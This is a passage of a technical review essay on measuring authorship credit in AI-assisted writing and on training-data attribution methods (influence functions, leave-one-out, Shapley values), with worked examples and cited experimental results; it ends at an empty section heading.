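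The score isn't a share, either, because the remainder isn't the model's contribution. Someone who writes an article without help can score 0 if a model would have come up with the same facts. Sharma and colleagues found lower scores for school essays than for news, and suggest this is because students use fewer little-known facts. They therefore warn against treating a score as proof of authorship or using it to penalise anyone.

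The procedure also does not check whether the facts are true. An invented arrest would probably be as hard for the model to predict as a real one, so a dishonest reporter could score as well as a careful one.

### A better comparison model

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and in these experiments it could not look anything up. A much better model might be able to supply the names of the people arrested in Venezuela, either unaided or with a web search. Sharma and colleagues count anything the model can easily get through such tools as something it could have written anyway. The article's score could then fall from 0.7 towards 0 even though its text stayed the same.

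The reporter might even contribute to the fall in the score. Once the article is published, developers can train the next model on it, or that model can find it online, so the facts become easy to produce because the reporter found them. Guo's proposal to subtract whatever standard tools can reproduce has a similar problem with dates, but in this case the person's own work can help lower the score.

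Keeping the old comparison model creates the opposite problem. When Sharma and colleagues used Llama to score articles written by another small model, Qwen3-8B, the collection as a whole got 0.5, although humans had supplied only the headlines. Llama's own articles got 0.6 after a program had paraphrased them to avoid detection. Sharma and colleagues think much of this comes from traces of style that survive the rewriting, and stricter rules for extracting facts did shrink the gap between Llama's articles and the paraphrased ones by 72%. But a different model may also know different things, so someone who submits a much newer model's essay unchanged would probably get credit for whatever Llama didn't know.

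They suggest using several comparison models to show how much the result depends on the choice of model. They didn't test a stronger model, so it is unclear how quickly scores would fall in practice.

For some purposes, the comparison model should clearly be up to date. A journal that can get an AI review of every paper for almost nothing wants to know what a human reviewer adds to it. If a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, a human who reports the same flaw no longer adds anything the journal needs, and the score should fall. A teacher who wants to know whether a student did the work has no such reason to lower the score, because the new model doesn't change how much thinking the student did.

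### Counting words

Words are a simpler common unit, and the share of them that a person wrote is at least definite. When only the finished text is available, software has to estimate who wrote each word. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, label every token as human or machine. Their method averages each token's score from an existing detector with the scores of its neighbours, because people and models usually write several words in a row. Averaging over too many neighbours would blur the boundary between human and machine passages, so the method adjusts the number as it goes. In one abstract co-written by a person and a model, it labelled 94% of the tokens correctly.

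Researchers can measure the human share of a text by recording how it was written. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) had 77 students write an essay with access to ChatGPT and logged every keystroke, paste and conversation. One measure is the fraction of words in the final essay that the student wrote. A second also counts deleting ChatGPT's text as human work. The researchers describe this second measure as an approximation of editing effort, not of thinking.

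Even with complete logs, researchers have to decide what to divide by. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied 302 people who wrote essays with a chatbot. They measured what share of the three-word sequences in the chatbot's replies also appeared in the essay, leaving out anything the person had already said. People who lost confidence in their ability during the task reused more of the chatbot's text than those whose confidence was stable, and they felt less like the author.

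But this measure is a fraction of the chatbot's replies, not of the essay. Suppose one person asks for a single draft and submits it unchanged, while another asks for five very different drafts and submits one unchanged. The overlap is 100% for the first person and about 20% for the second, although the chatbot wrote every word of both essays.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, avoids this confusion by reporting two fractions with different denominators. *Retention* is the fraction of the sentences in an AI draft whose content survives in the final version. *Intervention* is the fraction of the sentences in the final version that match nothing in the draft. If experts keep the content of 8 sentences from a 10-sentence draft and produce a 20-sentence report in which 10 sentences are new, retention is 80% and intervention is 50%. Retention describes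 how useful the draft was and intervention describes how much the experts added, so the two don't need to add up to 100%.

### Counting words and tracing ideas

In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that a detector called Pangram classified as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The editor of the opinion pages, Paul Gigot, said that what mattered was whether the piece reflected the author's own argument. Even an accurate count of the machine-written words wouldn't show whether the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

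*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a detector for the source of a text's ideas. The detector reduces a document to an outline of what the author decided to say, then predicts whether a person or an AI came up with that content. Nobody has a large collection of texts with reliable labels for the source of their ideas, so the researchers used Pangram's labels for a million web pages, on the assumption that the words and ideas of each page came from the same source. For training, they paraphrased the outlines so that little of the original wording was left for the detector to use.

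They then had AI models write documents from human plans with different amounts of detail. When the models had only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents as AI. When they had a full human outline, IdeaLens flagged only 7%, while a newer version of Pangram still flagged 92%. In the reverse experiment, people wrote 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these and Pangram flagged 8%.

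Pangram and IdeaLens give different results because they detect different things. Counting words would attribute essentially all of the 50 stories to people, while tracing the plots would attribute most of them to an AI. Averaging the two results wouldn't produce a better answer.

Even the plots didn't come entirely from the AI. The 16 stories that IdeaLens classified as human generally followed their outlines but added new events or details about the fictional world. Rajendhran and colleagues count these classifications as errors because the outlines came from an AI, but one could also say that the writers supplied some of the ideas. IdeaLens classifies each document only as human or AI, which its developers acknowledge doesn't suit documents with ideas from both.

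IdeaLens also flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's piece as AI, with a probability of 98.3%. That figure is the detector's confidence in its verdict, not the share of the ideas that came from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues add that it isn't direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece.

### Two histories behind one transcript

Amin and colleagues prove that software that measures the human share of a text from a chat transcript alone, however much it improves, cannot tell whether the user's prompt was their own work. Suppose a student pastes a detailed list of arguments into a chatbot, which turns it into an essay. The student may have spent a week developing the arguments, or may have just copied them from another chatbot. The prompt and the essay are identical in both cases, so any method that sees only this transcript must give the same answer to both.

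Call the student's true contribution $c$ in the first case and 0 in the second, and let $f$ be the method's answer. Its errors in the two cases are $|f-c|$ and $|f|$. The distance from 0 to $c$ can't be greater than the distance from 0 to $f$ plus the distance from $f$ to $c$, so

$$|f-c|+|f|\ \ge\ c$$

If two errors add up to at least $c$, the larger must be at least $c/2$, so in one of the two cases the method is wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. The best it can do is answer $c/2$ every time, which is wrong by exactly $c/2$ in both cases. Answering at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least $c$.

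If a student's true contribution is 0.8 in the honest case and 0 in the dishonest one, an estimate of 0.8 is off by 0.8 when the student is dishonest. An estimate of 0.4 reduces the worst-case error to 0.4 but is wrong for every student. The worst-case error grows with the contribution that the transcript appears to show.

The proof assumes the true contribution is a definite number, which is doubtful for something like the quality of an essay. But it holds for any definition that assigns different numbers to the two histories, even a simple one such as the fraction of the arguments the student came up with. It also covers methods that use only the finished text, since they have even less information.

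Amin and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, not an estimate of typical error. Suppose 95 of 100 students write their own prompts and have a true contribution of 0.8, while the other five copy theirs and have a contribution of 0. A method that always answers 0.8 has an average error of 0.04. That may be accurate enough for a study of how students use chatbots, but using it to certify individual essays would give the five copiers the same credit as the other students.

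Telling the two kinds of student apart requires evidence from outside the transcript, such as drafts, revision histories or authenticated logs. This evidence rules out some of the ways a text could have been written, but may leave more than one. Park and colleagues recorded everything that happened on their own website, but acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether participants had also used another chatbot. Rajendhran and colleagues needed 50 stories that people had written themselves, so they had 17 computer scientists write them in person.

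## Counterfactual definitions of training-data influence

If any kind of credit for AI-assisted work has a definite size, the influence of a training document seems a good candidate, because a developer who has the data and the code can delete the document, train the model again and compare the two models' answers. Nobody can test a student's work on an essay this way, since that would mean rerunning the student's week.

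A training document has a definite effect once someone has specified which two models to compare and what to compare them on. But "the effect of this document" can refer to several different comparisons, and these can rank the same documents very differently even when each is calculated accurately.

### Behaviour, intervention and process

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a training example by three choices:

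- The *behaviour* $B$ is the number one measures on a test input, such as the probability that the model gives the right answer.
- The *intervention* is what one does to the training example, such as deleting it or giving it more weight.
- The *training process* turns that change into another model, for instance by training again from scratch or by slightly adjusting the existing model.

The influence of example $k$ on test input $q$ is then

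$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta_k$ is the model that results from the intervention on example $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in training. Influence is therefore a difference, measured in the same units as the behaviour. It can be negative, and the formula does not constrain it by the influence of the other examples.

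Which training example has more influence can depend on the behaviour being measured. An image classifier gives each label a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a classifier distinguishes shirts from coats, and the test picture shows a shirt. More weight on one training picture would raise both logits by 1, while more weight on a second would raise only the shirt logit, by 0.5. The first picture has more influence on the shirt logit. But the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits, so only the second picture influences the probability of "shirt".

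Li and colleagues prove that two measures rank the training examples in the same order if one always rises when the other does. Every comparison starts from the same original model, so the order depends only on which altered model scores higher. The ratios between the effects can still change, as with the two measures of error for house prices. With the Shapley value, the ranking can change too, because the value averages over many starting points.

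### Four questions about one example

Most methods of training data attribution fix all three choices, though their users don't always state them. Li and colleagues classify the common methods as follows, where the *loss* is the error that training is meant to reduce, here the surprisal of the right answer.

| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature similarity** | Model's output | Add an artificial goal that ignores the label | One small update |
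| **Gradient similarity** | Loss | Add weight | One small update |
| **Trajectory-based methods** | Loss | Add weight | Effects combined along the training run |
| **Influence functions** | Loss | Add an infinitesimal weight | Re-optimisation near the existing model |
| **Leave-one-out** | Any | Remove | Retraining |

*Leave-one-out* deletes a training example and retrains the model, as would happen if a publisher withdrew a document before the next training run. *Finite upweighting* gives the example a specified amount of extra weight and finds the best model for the reweighted data.

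*One gradient step* adjusts the finished model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that one example. This shows how training on the example once more would change the model. *Re-optimisation* also starts from the finished model, but it gives the example slightly more weight and then trains the model to a new optimum, so the other examples can counteract the change. Influence functions use a formula to estimate the effect of re-optimisation.

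Feature similarity looks least like a counterfactual. It measures how alike two inputs are in the model's internal representation. Li and colleagues show that it exactly equals the effect of one artificial update that does not depend on the training example's label. The derivation is correct, but people who calculate similarities rarely want to know the effect of that update, so a score can have an exact counterfactual meaning that is of little interest to the people using it.

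Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already argued that influence functions and leave-one-out retraining measure different things. They divided the mismatch between the two methods' results into five parts and called three of them "gaps" instead of errors. One gap depends on whether retraining starts from new random parameters or from the finished model. If the training problem has only one best solution, both starting points lead to it, but a neural network usually has many, and the two can lead to different ones.

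People who download a finished model often can't retrain it to measure what an example contributed during training. For them, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead. The method trains the model a little further, once with the example and once without it, and compares the results. Sensitivity can differ from contribution, since a document that the model has memorized may have contributed a lot, while another round of training on it may change almost nothing.

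### Ranking pictures of clothes

When methods disagree about a large neural network, it's hard to tell whether they measure different things or one of them is inaccurate. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which inaccuracy could hardly explain a disagreement. They used FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories, and a simple classifier whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels. With a small penalty on large weights, this classifier has only one best setting of its weights, which they found almost exactly.

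They trained the model on 20,000 pictures. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, then changed one part of the question and ranked them again. They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's correlation*, the fraction of pairs of training pictures in the same order minus the fraction in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

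| Comparison | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss and soft margin** | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| **Loss and hard margin** | 0.747 | 87% | 93% |
| **Loss and logit** | 0.408 | 70% | 79% |
| **Removal and an extra weight of 0.00001** | 0.980 | 99% | 94% |
| **Removal and an extra weight of 0.1** | 0.771 | 89% | 59% |
| **One step and five steps** | 0.957 | 98% | 91% |
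| **One step and re-optimisation** | 0.043 | 52% | 38% |

The first three rows differ only in the behaviour measured. The *hard margin* is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, and the *soft margin* compares that logit with all the others at once. The soft margin rises exactly when the loss falls, so the rankings by soft margin and by loss had to agree.

Only the intervention changes in the next two rows. If the training objective averages over the 20,000 pictures, as is usual, an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies of one picture, so the result unsurprisingly differs from that of removing the picture once. A weight of 0.00001 is like adding a fifth of a copy, and the rankings are almost the same. Even then, the two methods disagreed in 22% of cases about whether a picture helped or harmed. Adding the same small amount to every score doesn't change the ranking,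 but it can change the sign of scores near zero.

The last two rows change the training process. Over the whole ranking, one step and re-optimisation agree barely more often than they would by chance, but they share 38% of their top 5%, compared with about 5% for unrelated rankings. The overall correlation therefore exaggerates the disagreement for someone who wants only the few most influential pictures. With an extra weight of 0.1, the correlation understates the disagreement, because more than 40% of the top pictures differ despite a correlation of 0.771.

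Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small neural network and photographs from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset. Two correlations were much as before, at 0.501 between loss and logit and 0.058 between one step and re-optimisation. But removal and extra weight now gave unrelated rankings, with correlations of −0.052 and 0.060 for two different weights, and their signs were opposite in roughly nine cases out of ten.

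This last result is harder to interpret. Bae and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches an optimum, so any further training changes its answers, whichever example has been altered. That might explain the signs, because further training could lower the loss both after removing a picture and after giving it more weight, although the picture's own effect should be opposite in the two cases. If so, much of what the experiment measured had little to do with the picture.

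### Steep and shallow directions

One step and five steps give nearly the same ranking, but continuing to the optimum gives an almost unrelated one because of *curvature*, which measures how sharply the training loss rises when the model moves away from its optimum in a given direction. In a steep direction, the other examples soon counteract the model's movement. In a shallow direction, they counteract it only weakly, so the model can move far if training continues long enough.

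*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) derives a formula for this. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the response to a constant push in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$r_K(\sigma)=\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}$$

After one step this equals $\eta$, whatever the curvature. As the number of steps grows, it approaches $1/\sigma$.

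Suppose a model has one steep direction with curvature 1 and one shallow direction with curvature 0.01, and the step size is 0.1, as in the FashionMNIST experiment. Example X pushes with strength 10 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. Example Y pushes with strength 1 in the steep direction and 5 in the shallow one. If the behaviour depends equally on both directions, the influences are:

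| | Steep response | Shallow response | Influence of X | Influence of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One step** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| **Five steps** | 0.41 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| **Re-optimisation** | 1 | 100 | 110 | 501 |

Five steps are too few for the difference in curvature to matter much, so X stays ahead. After re-optimisation, the shallow direction counts a hundred times as much as the steep one, so Y is far ahead. A real model has thousands of directions or more. If an example's pushes in the steep directions barely predict its pushes in the shallow ones, the two rankings will be nearly unrelated.

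Li and colleagues also added 0.01 to every curvature for their comparison with re-optimisation. This common safeguard, known as *damping*, prevents the shallowest directions from dominating completely. Bae and colleagues count damping among their three gaps because it keeps the new model close to the old one, which changes the question slightly. The choice of damping is therefore part of the training process too.

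### Two copies of a web page

Influence can be puzzling even without optimisation. Suppose the training data contains two copies of a web page with the answer to a quiz question, and the model answers correctly if it has trained on at least one of them. The behaviour is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Question | Copy A | Copy B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does removing only this copy destroy?** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
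| **What does this copy add if the other is absent?** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **What does it add on average over both orders?** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Removing both copies eliminates the correct answer, so the pair has an effect of 1. The first row is leave-one-out and the third is the Shapley value. All of these numbers are exact and follow from the same facts about the same model.

Bai and Zhi (2026) prove the general version in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* If $m$ interchangeable examples are together worth $\rho$, leave-one-out gives each 0 whenever $m$ is at least 2, and the Shapley value gives each $\rho/m$. They conclude that an example's value is a function of what else is in the training set, and that no single number can replace this function. With two copies, each is worth 1 if the other is absent and 0 if it is present.

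Ignoring this can make data selection worse. When Bai and Zhi used Shapley values to choose ten training examples from data with ten groups, the chosen examples covered only six groups on average. Random picks from ten large groups of equal size would cover about 6.5 on average. Choosing examples one at a time, taking account of earlier choices, covered 9.7.

The equal split between copies may also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers a data packager who duplicates a whole dataset and adds nothing to it. The Shapley value gives the packager as much as the people who created the data. The paper proposes to pay creators for the original data and packagers only for what they add. This is reasonable, but retraining cannot show which version came first, because training on the original has the same effect as training on the copy. A payment rule that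 treats them differently needs separate evidence of who created the data.

### Training data that depend on the model

The definitions so far assume that the rest of the training data stay the same when one example changes, but often they don't. A system that recommends articles learns from readers' clicks, and what it has already learned affects which articles it shows next. Developers also train language models on answers that the models themselves produced. In both cases, deleting an early example may change which later examples exist.

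*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates three choices for such cases. The *unit of attribution* can be an item in a dataset or one occasion on which the model learned from it. The *target* can be the final model, an earlier version of it or the final training reward. The *future semantics* determines whether later data stay as they were or are collected again by the altered model. The first two correspond roughly to Li and colleagues' intervention and behaviour. The third makes explicit a part of the training process that can be ignored when the dataset is fixed, because both options then give the same result.

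In Rege's main example, a program repeatedly chooses between two options and becomes more likely to repeat a choice that is rewarded. It divides each reward by the probability of the choice, so a rewarded choice changes the program more if it was unlikely. To keep the numbers simple, suppose both options always earn a reward. The program starts with a 25% chance of choosing option 1, chooses it and gets a reward, which raises the chance to 50%. It then makes a second choice and updates again, this time with a learning rate of 1.5.

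The table gives the program's average chance of choosing option 1 after the second round, with and without the update from the first reward.

| | With the first update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Second choice frozen** | 50% | 52% |
| **Program chooses again** | 50% | 28% |

With the second choice held fixed, the first reward seems to have made the program slightly less likely to choose option 1. Without that reward, the program would have been much less likely to choose option 1 in the second round, so a reward for choosing it would have shifted the program more towards it. But if the program is allowed to choose again in the second round, that lower likelihood also affects which option it chooses, and the first reward turns out to have raised the final chance of choosing option 1 by 22 percentage points. Rege proves that the two kinds of influence can have opposite signs.

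In general, the influence with new data equals the average influence with frozen data plus a correction for the change in the data that arrive. Knowing the frozen result for every possible sequence of later data isn't always enough to calculate this correction, because it depends on how the surroundings would respond to a different model. But if the model affects later data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices are known, researchers can often calculate the influence with new data by reweighting the existing records. The recommender's records might be enough if its readers behave the same way whatever it has learned, but not if its earlier mistakes drive some of them away.

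Rege also shows that for the two-option program the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither option becomes too unlikely. Frozen data are therefore a good approximation when each example changes the model only slightly, but a less suitable one when a single early success determines what the model trains on next.

### Removing a person from a conversation

In principle, the same three choices apply to a person working with a chatbot. The behaviour could be the grade of the finished essay, the intervention could be deleting the person's third message, and the process would be the rest of the conversation. The choice between frozen and new data also matters here. If the person's later messages stay as they were, they may refer to an outline that the chatbot never wrote. If the person can react to the change, someone has to know what they would have typed instead.

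*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) treats people and machines alike by using a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others and on background noise. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one changes its value, keeps the noise consistent with what actually occurred, and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

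For a training run, these equations exist as a program that one can run again, but for a person, somebody has to estimate them, usually from other people's behaviour. Experiments can provide such estimates as averages. In the study of 396 multiple-choice questions, random assignment showed how well people do without a chatbot, but not how a particular participant who discussed a question with GPT-4o would have answered it alone.

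The two definitions also treat chance differently. Li and colleagues average over the randomness in training, so their definition describes what tends to happen. The structural causal model keeps the noise consistent with what actually happened, so it describes a single case. Someone who asks for credit for an essay is usually asking about that particular essay.

Removing a person or a whole model also raises the question of what would replace them, as with Claude and the 3SUM proof. Deleting a document raises the same question to a lesser extent, because a developer who wants a fixed amount of training text would replace it with another. For documents, though, a developer can try both versions.

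Counterfactuals about a person and about a training example can therefore have the same form. For the example, though, somebody can usually specify the process completely and, with enough computing power, carry it out. The question "What if this student hadn't contributed?" leaves most of the process unspecified, and even a full description would be hard to test.

### Choosing a specification

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) says that a natural "ground truth" for attribution is how much the loss would have changed if some examples had been unavailable for training. It leaves open what else, besides loss, might count as the model's behaviour. On this view, influence is well defined once someone has fully specified the counterfactual.

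Two methods that give different rankings may both be correct if they measure different things, but at least one must be wrong if they measure the same thing. Specifying what each method measures is useful because nobody could otherwise tell these cases apart.

The purpose sometimes determines which specification to use. A publisher who wants to know what a model would lose without a book should ask about removing every copy and retraining, because removing one copy might change nothing. A developer deciding whether to buy a collection should ask what it would add to the data already there. Someone who has only a downloaded model can ask only about its sensitivity.

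In other cases the purpose is too vague to determine which measure of behaviour to use. Li and colleagues advise trying several and checking the results, for example by removing the selected examples and retraining. In their practical tests, including some on language models, the best measure varied with the method and with the fault they were looking for. This is sound advice for finding harmful examples, because retraining shows whether removing them fixes the fault. There is no comparable check for dividing credit among authors. A royalty based on the logit and one based on the loss could both be calculated accurately, and retraining wouldn't show which of them the authors deserve.

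### Why the effects need not add up

Dividing credit also requires the individual effects to add up to the combined effect. Influence functions usually score a group of examples by adding its members' scores. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that this additivity comes from the approximation, which treats every effect as linear. The real effect of removing a group and retraining isn't additive, as the two web pages show.

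They improve the approximation by adding a term for each pair of examples. For classifiers, they show that two similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label, but worth more together than separately if their labels differ, because the pair then shows where the boundary between the labels lies. Adding these terms brought the estimates closer to the results of actual retraining in all six combinations of data and model they tested. But each extra term belongs to a pair, so scoring individual examples still requires a rule for dividing it between the two.

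Scores that do add up can total zero. Doubling the weight of every training example doesn't change which model fits the data best. So for a model at its optimum, with no penalty on large parameters, the approximate effects of giving each example a little more weight must add up to zero. This holds both for influence functions and for the linear approximation to one gradient step. If three examples have scores of 3, −1 and −2, for instance, we can't turn the scores into shares by dividing by their total.

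Removing all the examples at once has a definite effect, since it leaves an untrained model. The Shapley value divides the difference between the trained and untrained models among the examples. The shares add up to that difference because of the efficiency axiom, which does not follow from any counterfactual about a single example.

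## Why influence functions and data values are unstable

Suppose a publisher and an AI company agree to define a book's influence as the change in a model's surprisal on a certain test text if the company deleted every copy of the book and retrained. They may still disagree about the number. The company will probably estimate it with a formula that takes less computing power than retraining, and the estimate may be inaccurate. If the company does retrain, it may get a different result each time, because training is partly random. More computing power helps with the inaccuracy of the formula, but only partly with the randomness of training.

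### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradient $\nabla L$ (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. This is the *optimality condition*. If example $k$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimises $L+\varepsilon\,\ell_k$ instead, and the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfies

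$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

The minimum moves as $\varepsilon$ grows, but the left side stays at zero. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. The chain rule then gives the effect on any behaviour $B$:

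$$\frac{dB}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla B(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

The last factor is the push the example gives the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss curves only slightly. The gradient of $B$ then converts that change into a change in behaviour. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the estimated effect of removal is the right-hand side multiplied by $-1/n$.

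Suppose a model has a single parameter and learns the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, with half the squared distance as its loss. The average is 10, the curvature is 1, and the gradient for the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. The formula predicts that removing the 30 changes the parameter by −20/5 = −4, to 6. The true average of the other four numbers is 5. The predicted change is a fifth too small because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes to the data, and removing one of five numbers is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, it would be only a thousandth too small.

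### Four assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation follows one minimum as it moves, so it assumes a *unique optimum*. But a tiny network whose output is the product of its two parameters, $a\times b$, can fit a target of 6 perfectly with 2 and 3 or with 1 and 6. Its loss has a valley of equally good solutions, and the random starting point determines where in the valley training ends. Large networks have many such valleys.

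The formula also needs an *invertible Hessian*. Inverting the Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction, which is zero along the floor of a valley. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation of $H$ with no negative curvatures and $\lambda$, the damping, is a small positive number. This makes the formula computable, but in a perfectly flat direction the response is $1/\lambda$, so reducing the damping from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the response ten times larger.

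*Convergence* is the assumption that training has reached the minimum. In Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, the researchers took an image classifier already trained on 1.2 million pictures and trained it for two more passes through the same data. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test picture and rose by 0.066 on another. Removing a single training picture would probably change the loss much less, so the effect of extra training could easily hide that change.

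The last assumption is that the change to the training data is small. One web page is a tiny fraction of a training set, but a large publisher's whole catalogue may not be. Even a tiny change can send training into a different valley, and calculations based on the slopes at the old minimum can't predict this.

The formula is also hard to compute. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares two ways to approximate the calculation. LiSSA repeats an update that takes little compute, and its error shrinks with every step. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with much smaller matrices for each layer, but some error remains however long it runs. The paper concludes that EK-FAC is much more accurate for large models, though its analysis assumes that EK-FAC gets the main directions of curvature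 exactly right and gets only their sizes wrong.

### Testing the formula against retraining

Basu and colleagues tested how much these violations matter. They began with small networks whose exact Hessian they could compute, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers. They removed training examples one at a time and trained the network further without each one. They then compared the true ranking of the examples with the estimated one using *Spearman's correlation*, which, like Kendall's, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

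Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The correlation was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature to flat directions, and 0.51 without it. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38, depending on the test picture. These figures cover only the training pictures with the highest estimated influence, and the estimates were much worse for lower-ranked pictures. For the classifier trained on 1.2 million pictures, the correlations were below 0.15.

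Weight decay didn't always help, either. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.69 for a small network called LeNet but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.42 for the larger ResNet-18.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. But they retrained only the last layer of each network. With the other layers fixed, the loss has a much simpler shape, so depth may matter less than it does when the whole network is retrained.

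Epifano and colleagues also found that the estimates failed for larger networks, but they suspect that the test was at fault as well as the formula. In some of their experiments, the loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. The correlation could also be misleading, since it was 0.85 for two networks but the estimated effects closely matched the true ones in only one of them. Estimates can rank the effects almost correctly and still get their sizes badly wrong, which is a problem because payments would depend on the sizes.

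Bae and colleagues give the most favourable interpretation of these failures. Of the five parts into which they divided the mismatch with retraining, only two are real errors, one from treating the effect as linear and one from solving the equations approximately. For most networks, these were at least ten times smaller than the mismatch due to asking a different question. They therefore defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It is the model $\theta$ that minimises

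$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell_k(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the existing model, which need not have converged, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the existing model's prediction. The new model gets worse at example $k$ while its other predictions and its parameters stay close to those of the existing model.

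Measuring this is sensible for someone looking for mislabelled pictures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, explicitly interprets its scores as responses to extra weight, not as predictions of retraining. But the publisher asked what the model would have been like without the book, and an accurate estimate of the response function doesn't show that.

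### Tests on language models

Removing one example from a large training set usually has too small an effect to measure, so researchers now test influence estimates on groups of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical test for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers retrain the model 100 times, each time on a random half of the training text. They predict each retrained model's loss by adding up the estimated influence of the text in its half. The *linear datamodeling score* is Spearman's correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

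That much retraining is impractical for a very large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to a model with 52 billion parameters, but used it to estimate the response function rather than the result of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting examples. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), redundant text and distractors in the training data make attribution less accurate.

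Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a more exact method on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The training text was half web text and half arithmetic. The method uses *unrolled differentiation*, which tracks the effect of extra weight on a block of text through every training step, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum.

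The method failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. The running derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, which could easily have occurred by chance.

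The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on four stretches of 100 steps, ranging from before the larger model could do the arithmetic to after it had mostly learned to. The correlation was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. A simpler method, which compares gradients at the start of the stretch, had a correlation near zero on the same tests. For the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when the stretches were lengthened to 400 steps, although these also used smaller batches of text.

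### Training again with another seed

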